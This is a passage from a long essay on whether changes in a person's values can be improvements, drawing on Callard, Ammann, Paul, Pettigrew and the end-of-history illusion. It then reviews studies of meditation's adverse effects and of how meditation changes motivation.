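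One remedy is to let the original agent set the limit. Before taking the first pill, Gandhi could leave the things he treasures most with a friend, who would have orders to destroy everything if Gandhi went past five pills. A reader of Armstrong's post suggests keeping the first Armstrong so that later versions have to persuade him before they go further. Developers who save an AI's original weights could do something similar, whereas a person has to rely on old diaries and friends. But a first version with a veto can also protect its prejudices.

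Without such a veto, an agent that notices a loss may not want to reverse it. The lawyer might find a diary from her first year of practice and read that she cried in her car after losing a case. She would see how much she had changed, but she might also feel sorry for her younger self and be glad that she no longer gets so upset.

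## The case that some changes of value are improvements

The lawyer who feels sorry for her younger self may be right. People get their first values from parents, neighbors and accidents of temperament, and it would be surprising if none needed correcting. Suppose a man whose family taught him to despise foreigners works beside some for ten years and comes to care about them. He never meant to change, and at twenty he would have turned down the job if he had known it would change how he felt. His change was value drift, and almost everyone would also call it an improvement.

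The third reading of self-directed change depends on cases like his. An agent that protects its values from all change also protects its mistakes, including those it can't see. On this view, an agent can learn values, and someone who has learned one may understand it better than she did before. But Gandhi could also claim to understand better after his last pill, when his old horror of killing seems to him like squeamishness. Defenders of this reading therefore need a way to tell improvement from harmful drift that doesn't rely only on the person's current values.

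### Working toward a value one does not yet have

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) begins with a puzzle about whether people can give themselves new values. Suppose a woman wants to be healthy, joins a gym and gradually comes to like exercise. Her new desire follows from a value she already had, so she hasn't fundamentally changed much. Now suppose her new value has no rational connection to her old ones. Then it came from luck or outside influence, and she didn't bring about the change herself. Callard adapts this dilemma from Galen Strawson, who thought nobody could escape it. Tracing values back to earlier choices doesn't help, because it eventually leads to a child too young to choose anything.

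Callard's answer is *aspiration*, the work of learning to care about something whose value one only partly grasps. In Conversations with Tyler's *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything (Ep. 38)* (2018), she gives the example of a student who takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music. If the student already loved the music, she wouldn't need the class, and if she saw no value in it, she would seem to have no reason to enroll. Callard thinks the student's reason has two parts. One concerns the person she hopes to become, and when asked about it, she can only say, a little hollowly, that the music is one of civilization's great goods. The other appeals to her as she is now and may embarrass her. Perhaps she admires some of the people in the class or likes to imagine herself leading a richer life.

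Callard calls this a *proleptic* reason. It distinguishes the student from a classmate who only wants a good grade and would happily get one without understanding any music. The student may want the grade too, and may bribe herself with chocolate to sit through a symphony, but she would refuse a shortcut that left her unable to appreciate it. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that the student could not arrive at this reason by reasoning soundly from her current desires. Callard therefore disagrees with the view that core values survive. Bostrom's agent, which wants to become compassionate, acts on a value it already holds, while the music student is looking for a value she doesn't have yet.

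In the goal-preservation argument, the present self sets the standard that the later self has to meet. For Callard, the later self sets the standard. The student's efforts succeed or fail by the standard of the listener she is trying to become, whom she looks up to and tries to understand, even though it is her earlier efforts that produce that listener. Callard compares the self to a boat that its crew must rebuild at sea. They can never leave it and start again, but the new planks don't have to resemble the old ones, so a rowboat could become a warship with three banks of oars.

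People who rebuild their values give up goods they know for one they can't yet judge, as Callard acknowledges. Some connect their indifference to music with being unpretentious, and others treasure the freedom of having no children. It helps that the process is slow. Thomason, in *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, stresses that future parents daydream about having children and watch other people's, and that the moment of decision comes in the middle of a longer process. Someone who changes this way has many chances to stop, unlike someone who takes a pill.

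Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, agrees with Callard that people work toward new values but doubts that they need a special kind of reason to do it. He used to detest running but made himself do it because he liked being outdoors and having a clear head. Running became easier, and he began to enjoy things about it that he hadn't noticed before, such as persisting through pain. He had enough ordinary reasons to run at every moment, and he gained more of them until he loved running for its own sake. He also thinks it is normal to have only a vague grasp of one's goal. A music student, for example, can say that people she respects love music and that she wants to find out why.

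His account is simpler, and it resembles the way the former Christian came to value helping the poor. But it makes improvement harder to tell from drift. If each step only has to make sense given the person's reasons at the time, a runner's progress has the same structure as Gandhi's, and we can't tell from the steps alone whose values are improving.

Callard's account separates the two only by assuming the answer. She first thought that people could aspire to anything they could value, and tried to describe someone aspiring to be a gangster. As she told Conversations with Tyler, every version of the story could equally be about ambition, in which a person pursues on a larger scale what he already wants. She concluded that we count someone as aspiring only if we think what he is moving toward is good. So a woman who wonders whether her growing devotion to a guru is aspiration must first decide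 whether what he teaches is good. She can't leave that decision to the people around her, because Callard's aspirants depend on teachers and friends who already love what the aspirants are trying to love, and a guru's followers fit that description well.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Nora Ammann tries to judge a change of value by the process that produced it rather than by the new value. She argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that human values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems increasingly influence which changes people undergo.

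To support the first claim, Ammann considers a child who hates violence. The child might grow up to be a pacifist, or might decide that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep people safe. Both positions develop naturally from the same early feeling, so the adult's values weren't already present in the child. Ammann counts a change as genuine only if it could have gone another way. She thinks such changes are unavoidable, because people have limited minds and keep meeting situations they don't yet have values about.

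Someone could reply that these are only changes of means, and that a man who learns to love poetry may just have found a new source of pleasure. Ammann answers that one can always invent a deeper value that stayed fixed, and that a theory able to explain every possible change explains none. This is a good answer to anyone who names the deeper value after the change, but a weaker one to someone who names it in advance and predicts what the poetry lover would do if poems stopped giving him pleasure.

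Ammann borrows her idea of legitimacy from political philosophy, where it concerns how a government came to power and how it rules. She compares people who all end up loving jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert, suspects that he is missing something, and spends weeks listening until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make her love it. Both acquire the same value, so what troubles us about Elsa must be how she acquired it. Ammann's criterion is self-determination, meaning how far the person directed the process and whether they could still slow, stop or redirect it. Finley, whose video feed kept recommending jazz, falls in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but the company designed the feed for its own profit, and such feeds can become compulsive.

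One reader objects that a good change may require giving up the power to stop. He compares it to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway would be dangerous. If a person wants to cross now, and would still want to after learning and reflecting much more, he thinks the crossing is acceptable even if the person can't change course on the way. Ammann sees merit in this objection, but doubts that there is a single, well-informed future self to ask, and points out that nobody can consult it at the time. She also accepts that her criterion will sometimes rule out good results, such as by forbidding someone to press a button that would magically make everyone in the world peaceful.

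The lawyer's case shows a different weakness in the criterion. She chose to meditate and could have quit any week, so her process looks about as legitimate as Daniel's. But people can only correct a change they notice, and she didn't notice that she was losing interest in her clients. Unless the criterion requires some means of noticing, many of the losses that worry defenders of the second reading will count as legitimate. The man who learned to care about foreigners presents the opposite problem, because his change was an improvement but owed very little to self-determination. Legitimacy is a reasonable guide to when other people should interfere, but it doesn't settle whether a change was for the better.

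Ammann also holds that blocking legitimate change is a harm. A society that arbitrarily kept people from exploring new ways to live would deny them a basic freedom, even if it left their existing values untouched. She draws on John Stuart Mill, who defended free speech partly because people have often been confidently wrong. That record of error is also a reason to let people revise what they care about.

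Measuring values too precisely is a subtler way to block change, an idea Ammann adapts from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Once a school scores its students by grade average, everyone focuses more on what grades capture and less on wisdom and curiosity. People then rarely come across anything that could show them what the measure leaves out. An AI system that screens job applicants may make this worse. A human recruiter sometimes meets an unusual candidate and realizes that the firm was looking for the wrong thing, but the system applies the original criteria more reliably. On this argument, perfect goal preservation also does harm, because the firm has less chance to learn that its criteria were bad.

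### Choosing what one cannot imagine

Self-determination is worth less if people can't know what they are choosing. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people facing some of life's largest decisions can't know this in the way they usually try to. She builds on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about color but has never seen any. Mary can't know what seeing red is like until she sees it (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013).

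Paul says much the same of a first child in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*. A person who has never had a child can't properly picture life as a parent, and having one may also change what she thinks is good. She therefore has no sound basis for the value she puts on becoming a parent, and a choice based on it isn't rational, even though it seems natural to decide by imagining how good that life would be. The same applies to someone who decides against children because of how she imagines life with them.

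Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, quotes a passage in which Paul allows that people can rationally decide to have a child. Paul rules out only one method, which is to imagine the outcomes, assign values to them and choose on that basis. A person might instead choose because she wants to discover what she would become. Rushton adds that refusing such an experience doesn't prevent change, since someone who resolves in her early twenties never to risk one will also be a different person by middle age.

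The obvious reply is that we can ask people who have done it. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), maintains that people can decide rationally whether to try to have a child, as he first argued in 2013. He quotes Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy, who write that when would-be parents hear that many parents are dissatisfied, it is "simply a rationalization" for them to tell themselves they knew it would be different for them. That seems a better argument for taking testimony seriously than for ignoring it. If four in ten people who resemble you regret a decision, a reasonable first estimate of your own risk of regret is 40%.

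Testimony has a more serious limitation when values change. The parents, monks or converts whom a person asks will judge their lives by the values they now have, and those who left the monastery aren't there to answer. The person can still learn a lot by asking for facts instead of verdicts. If the lawyer asks long-term meditators how many hours they give to their work and whether their old friends still see them, she can judge the answers by her own values, whereas "Was it worth it?" would get an answer based on theirs.

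### Weighing past, present and future selves

Even if the lawyer knew exactly how she would change, she would still have to decide whose opinion counts. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person treat her past, present and future selves somewhat like a group that must decide together. Each self assigns the option a value, u, and each receives a weight, w, with the weights adding up to 1. The value of an option is then

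V = w(past) × u(past) + w(present) × u(present) + w(future) × u(future).

Suppose the lawyer is choosing between a year-long retreat and another year at her firm. As a student she vowed to fight for people who couldn't afford a lawyer, and she also takes that past self's views into account. The table shows invented ratings from 0 to 10. The future self in the first row is the person she would become through the retreat, and the one in the second row is an older lawyer.

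| Option | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-long retreat | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Year at the firm | 8 | 6 | 6 |

If she gives these selves weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the retreat scores 5.1 and the firm 6.4, so she should stay at the firm. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the retreat scores 6.8 and the firm 6.2, so she should choose the retreat. If she keeps the past self's weight at 0.1, the retreat scores higher whenever the future self's weight is above 0.48. The goal-preservation argument is the special case in which the present self has all the weight, and in that case she should stay at the firm.

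The method can also handle some of Paul's uncertainty. Suppose the lawyer thinks there is a 70% chance that her future self will rate the retreat at 9 and a 30% chance that she will rate it at 3. The average is 7.2. With the second set of weights, the retreat's score falls to about 5.7 and the firm again scores higher. The retreat would score higher only if the chance of a 9 were above five in six. To make this calculation, she only needs to estimate how people like her tend to rate the retreat afterwards, not imagine what the experience would be like.

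Paul responds that the present self still chooses the weights. After the retreat, the lawyer might think that her student self deserved no weight, and there is no neutral judge to decide which weighting is correct. Asking what weights she would like to have only raises the same question about that preference. The ratings are also a problem, because a practice that makes people content with nearly everything will produce future selves who give high ratings. The formula will then favor that practice even if it improved nothing except their mood. Pettigrew's method is most useful for showing what a decision depends on, which in the lawyer's case is how much authority to give a future self who doesn't exist yet.

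### The end of history illusion

People may also underestimate how much they will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson tested this in *The End of History Illusion* (2013), a set of studies with more than 19,000 participants aged 18 to 68. Some participants described themselves now and ten years earlier, and others described themselves now and as they expected to be in ten years. The researchers then compared, for example, the change that 18-year-olds predicted with the change that 28-year-olds remembered. People of all ages expected their personality, values and preferences to change less over the next decade than people ten years older said theirs had changed over the past decade.

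The illusion also appeared in what people would pay. On average, participants would pay $129 to see their current favorite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favorite band from ten years ago perform now.

The main comparison depends on memory, and the older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this against a large US survey that had tested the same people about ten years apart, and concluded that poor prediction explained at least part of the gap. But they checked only personality, not values. In the Dutch panel that Leijen and colleagues followed, hedonism seems to have changed little apart from measurement noise, so anyone there who had predicted little change in it would have been roughly right.

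There is also a statistical problem. Suppose a woman rates tradition at 4, and in ten years her rating is equally likely to be 3 or 5. Her most sensible single prediction is 4, even though her rating is certain to change by a point. An older woman whose rating has already changed this way will correctly report a change of one point. Comparing the two would show an illusion even though neither made a mistake. This doesn't explain the concert prices, but an old favorite differs from a current one in other ways, such as that its fans have often seen it already.

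The studies still give a person some reason to distrust the feeling that she has finished changing. They are much weaker evidence about whether she can foresee what a particular practice will do, because they concern ordinary decades rather than years spent trying to change who one is.

### What later approval shows

Foresight is poor, but a person's later approval of a change doesn't prove that it was an improvement. A sister might join a strict church at thirty, and her brother might leave the same church at thirty. Ten years later, each might be glad of the change and say they had been blind before. If later approval were proof, gaining this faith and losing it would both be improvements. Both could be improvements if the question is which life suits each of them. But if the question is whether obedience to God matters for its own sake, they can't both have moved closer to the truth.

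Approval of a change in one's values is weaker evidence of improvement if people often approve of changes for the worse too. Suppose a change is as likely to be good as bad, and 90% of people whose values improved approve of the change. Suppose 80% of people whose values got worse also approve, because they now judge by the worse values. Someone's approval then raises the chance that her values improved from 50% to only about 53%, while disapproval lowers it to 33%. If only 20% of the second group approved, approval would raise the chance to 82%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why regret deserves more attention than satisfaction. New Hampshire Public Radio quotes a similar warning from Paul and Healy, who think people shouldn't congratulate themselves for being happy with their choice about whether to have children.

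Molouki and Bartels (2017), in *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, asked 292 people online to imagine 40 of their characteristics changing. One group imagined that each would improve, another that it would worsen, and a third that it would change in an unspecified way. Participants rated whether they would still be themselves after each change, from 0 ("really be myself") to 100 ("not at all be myself"). Ratings averaged 27 for improvements, 50 for worsening and 44 for unspecified changes. In the third group, changes to moral characteristics, which included values and religious faith, were the most disruptive, averaging 63, while changes to memories averaged 26. But participants thought they would remain largely themselves after an improvement of any kind, even a moral one.

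Expectations and wishes also mattered. In a second study, imagined worsening scored 72 for characteristics that people had expected to stay the same and 39 for ones they had expected to get worse. In a third, participants considered something about themselves that they wanted to improve. They scored 15 when they imagined it improving and 33 when they imagined it staying the same, so imagining no change made them feel less like themselves than imagining improvement did. Two further studies found similar results after controlling for how good people already thought each characteristic was. Molouki and Bartels suggest that people include how they expect to develop in their idea of who they are, and so hardly treat improvement as change.

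These changes were imagined, and the researchers told participants which ones were improvements. A real convert has to judge for herself whether she has improved, and she judges partly by her new values. If the pattern holds for her, she will feel that she has become more truly herself whenever she approves of the result. Her brother would feel the same about leaving. A sense of continuity is poor evidence that core values survived, so we can't rely on it to support the first reading.

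A person may also approve of a change in her values because she is making the best of her situation. In Aesop's fable, the fox can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), uses the term *adaptive preferences* for desires that adjust to what a person can get without her intending it. He distinguishes them from desires that someone deliberately shapes. Suppose the lawyer stopped caring about rank a month after her firm passed her over for partner. She may credit meditation even though she would have stopped caring anyway to spare herself the disappointment. Such contentment can hide injustice, as when people who have never had a choice say they don't want one.

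Elster's remedy is to see what happens when the option returns. If the firm now offers the lawyer a partnership and she immediately wants it again, her indifference was an adaptation. If she considers the offer calmly and declines, her indifference looks more like something she learned. The test can mislead, since habits and addictions also persist when circumstances change, but it can at least detect indifference that lasts only while the option is unavailable.

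The same idea suggests how to make later approval stronger evidence. The sister's approval would be more convincing if she could leave her church without losing her home and friends, and more still if she had lived outside it for a year and gone back. Before joining, she could also have written down what would make her think things had gone wrong, such as no longer speaking to her brother. Her memory of what she used to want can't replace that record, because converts' recollections don't always match other evidence. Researchers should include people who quit as well as those who stayed, and ask friends who never joined about the change.

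The strongest evidence that a change of value is an improvement would be that the earlier self could be persuaded of it. The man who learned to care about foreigners could explain to himself at twenty that his family had lied about them, and the younger man might eventually agree. If the sister can only say that he would have to believe before he could understand, her approval gives an outsider very little evidence. A change can still be an improvement even if no argument would have persuaded the earlier self. This might be true of a man who was too cruel at twenty to listen, but people would have to argue about cruelty itself, because his own views before and after the change would not settle whether he had improved.

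## Meditation: adverse effects and changes in motivation

Meditation should be a good test of these three readings. Millions of people practice it, many to become calmer or kinder, and some of the traditions behind it openly aim to change what practitioners want. But researchers looking for its unintended effects have mostly counted unpleasant experiences, which are different from changes in values, so most of them would have recorded the lawyer as unharmed.

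Their work is still useful here because it includes some findings about motivation and feeling, and because it shows how much the number of inner changes people report depends on the question they are asked. That problem is probably worse for changes in values, which are harder to notice than panic.

### How often meditation has unwanted effects

Published estimates of how many meditators experience adverse effects range from under 4% to over half. Farias, Maraldi and colleagues (2020), in *Adverse events in meditation practices and meditation-based therapies*, reviewed 83 studies and counted anything harmful or distressing that happened during or after meditation. The pooled rate was 3.7% in experiments and 33.2% in observational studies, such as surveys. At least part of this gap is probably due to undercounting in experiments, because researchers who run clinical trials have to report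 serious events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, but not milder ones, which they often miss. The recorded events included a strained neck, a stroke and an increase in false memories after a single 15-minute session.

People also rarely volunteer bad experiences. *Defining and Measuring Meditation-Related Adverse Effects in Mindfulness-Based Programs* (Britton, Lindahl and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 96 people who had taken an eight-week course of mindfulness-based cognitive therapy, which combines meditation with techniques from psychotherapy. An interviewer who had no part in the teaching asked about 44 specific experiences, and 58% of participants had had at least one unpleasant effect. The researchers also asked a single open question about unexpected or unpleasant experiences, which underestimated the true rate by 70%, according to Brown University's *Making mindfulness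 meditation more helpful* (2021). Some participants keep quiet because they are ashamed or want to please the teacher, and teachers tend to take silence as a good sign.

The clearest evidence that reported rates depend on the question comes from *Incidence and Predictors of Meditation-Related Unusual Experiences and Adverse Effects* (Van Dam, Targett and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 886 American meditators. When asked about challenging, difficult or distressing experiences, 31.4% reported one. On the main checklist, 58.4% of the same meditators reported an adverse effect, and on another checklist 78.3% ticked at least one item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Does Meditation Come With Side Effects?*, the main checklist had 30 items, and participants rated how intense each experience was, whether it was good or bad, and whether it disrupted their daily lives.

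Goldberg, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of meditation-related adverse effects in a population-based sample*, had asked 434 US adults almost the same general question, with a similar result of 32.3%. Most of those who reported such an experience said it had happened only rarely. Schlosser, Sparby and colleagues (2019), in *Unpleasant meditation-related experiences in regular meditators*, asked about "particularly unpleasant" experiences, such as fear or an altered sense of self, and 25.6% reported one.

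| Study | Participants | Question | Reported an effect | Impaired functioning | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlosser and colleagues | 1,232 regular meditators | Any particularly unpleasant experience that meditation may have caused | 25.6% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Goldberg and colleagues | 434 US adults who had ever meditated | General question; checklist of 11 items | 32.3%; 50.0% | 10.6% | Impairment of a day or less for 7.1%, a month or more for 1.2% |
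| Britton and colleagues | 96 people after an eight-week course | Interview about 44 experiences | 58% | 37% | Lasting bad effects for 6% to 14% |
| Van Dam and colleagues | 886 US meditators | General question; checklist of 30 items | 31.4%; 58.4% | 9.1% | — |

In both US surveys, about one meditator in ten reported some trouble functioning because of meditation. In the interviews, 37% of the 96 participants reported some impairment, and 6%, only about six people, had impairment lasting more than a month. The interviewers asked about each effect separately and the participants were seeking help with anxiety, depression or stress, both of which may have raised the figures.

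The choice of sample also matters. Schlosser and colleagues surveyed people who still meditated at least once a week, which excluded anyone who had quit because it went badly. Goldberg and colleagues included people who had tried meditation only once. Even so, 88.7% of their participants were glad to have meditated, as were 87.9% of those who reported a bad experience on the general question. Whether these participants were later glad to have meditated is therefore almost no help in identifying which of them it had upset.

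### Whether meditation causes these effects

All these figures depend on people's own judgment that meditation caused what they felt, and that judgment may be wrong. *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training* (Beloborodova, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes studies of distressed Americans who used a meditation app. In the first study, 27.9% of 315 students reported challenging, difficult or distressing experiences over two weeks. In the second, the researchers asked 396 adults only about distressing experiences, because challenge and difficulty are also part of learning other skills, such as playing a musical instrument. Over four weeks, 10.1% reported distressing experiences, and 3% reported some impairment, which usually lasted a day or less.

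In the second study, 47 people had used the app's lessons but had never meditated or had done only a five-minute introduction. They reported bad experiences about as often as everyone else, which suggests that much of the distress had causes other than meditation. But in a group this small, a 10% rate would mean only about five people reporting distress, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

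Trials with a waiting list are stronger evidence. Beloborodova and colleagues cite three trials of digital meditation programs in which people assigned to meditate were less likely than those still waiting to become more depressed or anxious. So for beginners who practice a little each day, meditation probably prevents more distress than it causes. It could still harm a minority of them, and we can't infer much from these trials about long retreats, which Van Dam and colleagues found to be associated with more adverse effects.

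Meditation may also make people notice more. *First, do no harm* (2021) describes people whose daily reports got worse after mindfulness training, and suggests that the training may have made them more aware of how they already felt. This would be a serious problem for anyone measuring values. If a man learns to notice his impatience with his children, he may rate himself as less kind than he did a year earlier, even though he has become kinder.

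Strange experiences are also common outside meditation. *Altered States of Consciousness are Prevalent and Insufficiently Supported Clinically* (Wright, Galante and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,135 people, whether or not they meditated. 45% reported having had an altered state without drugs, such as a sense of unity or of leaving the body, and 13% said that moderate or worse suffering followed. Earlier work cited in the paper links such states to less fear of death and less interest in material things. If these links are causal, some people's values may change after an experience they did nothing to bring about.

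### Changes in motivation, feeling and the sense of self

*The varieties of contemplative experience* (Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues, 2017) has the most detailed evidence about what meditators come to want. It is based on interviews with 60 Western Buddhists, 20 each from the Theravāda, Zen and Tibetan traditions, and with 32 teachers and clinicians. Lindahl and colleagues deliberately looked for meditators who had run into difficulties, so their percentages can't be applied to meditators in general. The meditators interviewed were also unusually committed. Six in ten taught meditation, and 43% had practiced for more than 10,000 hours.

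The researchers identified 59 types of experience in the interviews, across seven domains: thinking, perception, emotion, the body, motivation (which researchers call the *conative* domain), the sense of self and social life. The most common type was fear and anxiety, which affected 82% of the meditators. A change in motivation or goals was second, at 78%.

That figure is weaker evidence of value change than it looks, because the category covers any change in motivation or goal-directed behavior, including welcome changes. It would include a woman who has always wanted peace of mind above all and leaves her job to meditate full time, even though only her means have changed. It would also include a man who used to love his work for its own sake and no longer cares about it. Lindahl and colleagues note that changes in motivation often came with changes in worldview, which 48% reported, so some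 of these people may have changed their beliefs about what was worth doing rather than their final values.

Some narrower categories are more worrying. Eighteen percent, or 11 people, had stopped wanting to do things they used to enjoy or had lost the motivation to pursue their goals. Seventeen percent had fewer or weaker emotions, and a few had none at all. A quarter had lost what the researchers call the basic sense of self, to the point of feeling that they no longer existed or that other people couldn't see them. Twenty-two percent reported a change in the *narrative self*, which is how a person understands who she is over time, often in relation to her values and goals. That category is probably the closest to value change, but it also doesn't distinguish a new value from a new description of an old one.

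A person can lose a feeling without losing the value behind it. A mother who feels nothing when she picks up her daughter, and is horrified by this, still has the second-order desire to love her child, and she will probably look for help. If she feels nothing and it doesn't bother her, she may have lost the value as well. Lindahl and colleagues recorded how distressed people were, but distress is an ambiguous sign of value loss, because someone who has lost the value may be less distressed than someone who has lost only the feeling.

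Britton and colleagues similarly found that some participants felt detached or emotionally switched off after meditating. A very anxious person may welcome this, and meditators often learn to accept whatever they experience instead of treating it as a problem. But detachment tended to predict more serious and lasting trouble in daily life. Brown University quotes Britton as saying that, for dissociation, "this approach isn't going to work." These findings are the best evidence from meditation research that a person can miss a harmful change because it feels good. They concern functioning, though, and a person who functions badly may still care about the same things.

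The checklist used by Goldberg and colleagues includes a few items relevant to caring, and their sample was much closer to the general population. Because of meditation, 16.1% reported trouble enjoying things, 18.0% felt distant or cut off from other people, and 19.6% felt disconnected from everything. For each item, between 3% and 4% said it had lasted at least a month. Fifteen of the 434 people felt disconnected from everything for that long, but only five reported impairment lasting a month or more. At least ten people therefore felt disconnected for a month or more without reporting impairment that lasted as long, and a doctor who asked only about functioning would not have learned how they felt.

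In Lindahl and colleagues' sample, the difficulties lasted much longer, with a median of one to three years. Most participants had moderate or severe impairment in some part of their lives, and 17% had needed to be hospitalized. About 60% said that their difficulties eased when they practiced less, and a similar share said that the difficulties returned when they practiced more. For a sample chosen after the fact, this is decent evidence that meditation caused the difficulties, and it is stronger evidence than the fact that 93% of participants blamed meditation.

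### Who decides whether a change is good

Lindahl and colleagues chose not to sort the experiences into benefits and side effects, and they found little agreement in the interviews about which were which. When the boundary between self and world dissolved, some people felt bliss and others felt terror. Beloborodova and colleagues asked people to rate such effects from 1 (very distressing) to 5 (very positive). Greater sensitivity to sound had an average rating of 4.1, even though it is on a checklist of adverse effects, while feeling distant from others averaged 2.5.

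Traditions disagree too. Lindahl and colleagues describe how some Tibetan lineages cultivate bliss, clarity and a mind free of concepts as signs of progress, while other teachers dismiss the same states as obstacles. Teachers therefore have a lot of influence over how a student interprets losing interest in her career. One might congratulate her, and another might tell her to stop meditating and see a therapist. Nearly all the meditators (97%) said their relationship with a teacher had affected their difficulties, for better or worse.

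Teachers and clinicians also explained difficulties differently from the people who had them. Seventy-nine percent of these experts mentioned the student's stage of practice, compared with 43% of the meditators, and the experts often implied that the trouble would pass as the student advanced. Experts were also twice as likely to mention psychiatric history. Some of this gap is expected, since an expert is describing many students and a meditator only herself. But a student who is told that her indifference is a stage has a reason to keep practicing, and if it is actually a loss, she may continue until she no longer minds it.

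### Traditional safeguards

Buddhist writers knew about these risks long before psychologists did. The *Śūraṅgama Sūtra*, a classic Mahāyāna text, lists fifty deceptive experiences that can arise in meditation. It warns particularly about pleasant ones, because they can persuade a meditator that she has advanced and lead her to think and behave badly. Theravāda texts use the term "corruptions of insight" for blissful states that meditators mistake for insight. On this view, a meditator who is satisfied with her progress has reason to ask someone else to assess it.

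Ethical training is another safeguard. *Defining Contemplative Science* explains that some traditions classify mental qualities as virtuous, non-virtuous or neutral, and that their training aims to strengthen the virtuous ones and weaken the non-virtuous ones. Meditation alone may not favor virtuous qualities. Farias and colleagues mention historical reports that people used it to depersonalize soldiers. A student who also keeps a vow not to harm anyone is at least practicing avoiding harm as often as she practices letting go of her reactions.

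Some evidence suggests that a religious or supportive context reduces adverse effects. In Schlosser and colleagues' survey, the odds of a particularly unpleasant experience were 36% lower for religious meditators, or 28% lower after adjusting for the continent they lived in, though religious people may simply judge the same experiences more favorably. *The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation*, the plan for a study that will follow meditators over time, cites evidence that adverse effects are more common after initial instruction, when secular meditators usually have less support. But three-quarters of the meditators whom Lindahl and colleagues interviewed were working with a teacher when their difficulties began, so having a teacher does not always prevent difficulties.

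People who meditate outside a tradition might have to turn to a doctor for the help a teacher would otherwise give. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Meditation provides calming solace — except when it doesn’t* (2025), the meditation researcher Matthew Sacchet thinks clinicians either don't take negative experiences seriously or don't know about them. In the survey by Wright and colleagues, 63% of those who suffered after an altered state didn't seek help.

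More importantly, these safeguards protect the tradition's values, which the student may not share. A Buddhist teacher could watch the lawyer carefully, see that she no longer needs her clients to win, and conclude that her meditation is going well. Lindahl and colleagues suggest that some adverse reactions come from this kind of mismatch, where a person wants relief from stress but the practice is meant to transform her.

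### Tests of conduct and priorities

If meditation changes values in the direction that Buddhist traditions intend, experienced practitioners should be less attached to themselves and give more to others. In *Death and the Self* (2018), the philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues tested the related prediction that people who deny a lasting self fear death less and are more generous. They compared monastic Tibetan Buddhists with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus and Westerners. The monastics denied a lasting self most strongly, but they feared death more than any other group and were the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer.

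This result is weak evidence about meditation. Monastic education involves a lot of study and debate, and the researchers chose participants because they were monastics, not for their long experience of meditation. People who fear death may also be more likely to enter a monastery. The question about generosity was hypothetical, and most people never face that choice in practice. The study does show that someone can sincerely accept a doctrine about the self while the attitudes it is supposed to change stay much as they were. The same may be true of converts to any demanding view.

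Experiments can rule out the possibility that differences between meditators and other people only reflect who chooses to meditate. Michael Poulin and colleagues (2021) gave adults either a brief mindfulness exercise or a control exercise, then an opportunity to help a charity. Mindfulness increased helping among people who thought of themselves as closely connected to others and reduced it among those who thought of themselves as independent. A second experiment, which prompted participants to think in one of these two ways beforehand, found the same pattern. One reading is that mindfulness strengthens whatever outlook a person brings to it, which fits the view that core values survive. But the effects followed a single short exercise, so they can't show a lasting change in what people cared about.

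Jochen Gebauer and colleagues (2018) followed 93 yoga students for 15 weeks and 162 meditators for four weeks. Participants viewed themselves more favorably, compared with other people, when they had just practiced than when they had not, even though both practices are supposed to quiet the ego. The researchers call this "self-enhancement", which is different from Schwartz's value of the same name. A person can think she is unusually compassionate without wanting more power. If meditation makes people rate themselves higher on the qualities that meditators admire, their questionnaire scores for compassion will rise whether or not they have become more compassionate.

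In 2018 Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil pooled trials of whether meditation makes people more prosocial, meaning kinder and more helpful. They found a moderate increase overall, which came from compassion and empathy, and no effect on aggression, prejudice or feelings of connection. Compassion rose only when the meditation teacher was one of the study's authors, and only in comparison with people on a waiting list, not with people who did some other activity. The participants may have been responding to an enthusiastic teacher, or to having something worthwhile to do.

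Evidence on motives is similarly mixed. *Practice Matters* compared the reasons that non-meditators, novices and advanced meditators gave for protecting the environment. More experienced meditators were somewhat more likely to regard it as part of who they are, and less likely to see no point in it. Level of practice accounted for about 5% of the differences between people on the first measure and about 7% on the second. The groups did not differ in how much they enjoyed such activities for their own sake. The researchers surveyed each person once, so they can't tell whether meditation produced the motives or the motives led people to meditate.

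Meditators' reasons for meditating may also change. Peter Sedlmeier and a colleague found that more experienced meditators are more likely to seek insight and spiritual experience, according to *Differential relationship between meditation methods and psychotic-like and mystical experiences*. *A qualitative study of motivations for meditation in anthroposophic practitioners* also cites a survey in which the only significant difference between people with less than a year of practice and those with more was that the newer ones more often hoped to reduce physical pain. If people start meditating to lower their blood pressure and continue in order to reach liberation, they may have acquired a new final value. But those who only wanted lower blood pressure may have stopped once they achieved it, so the remaining meditators would be more spiritually motivated even if no one's values had changed.

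The 2026 app studies add a little evidence. In the second, 93.7% of users reported positive experiences. The researchers asked whether users felt more connected to others and appreciated the people in their lives more, and on average, users agreed with three of the four positive statements on the list. The app had taught them for four weeks that connection and gratitude were worth cultivating, and one module covered identifying personal values and acting on them. Their answers may show that they cared more about other people, or that they had learned what the app was meant to promote.

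Few studies measure people's values before they start meditating and again years later, so nobody can say with much confidence how much meditation changes those values. Because value questionnaires are noisy, such a study would need several surveys before practice begins and a comparison group.

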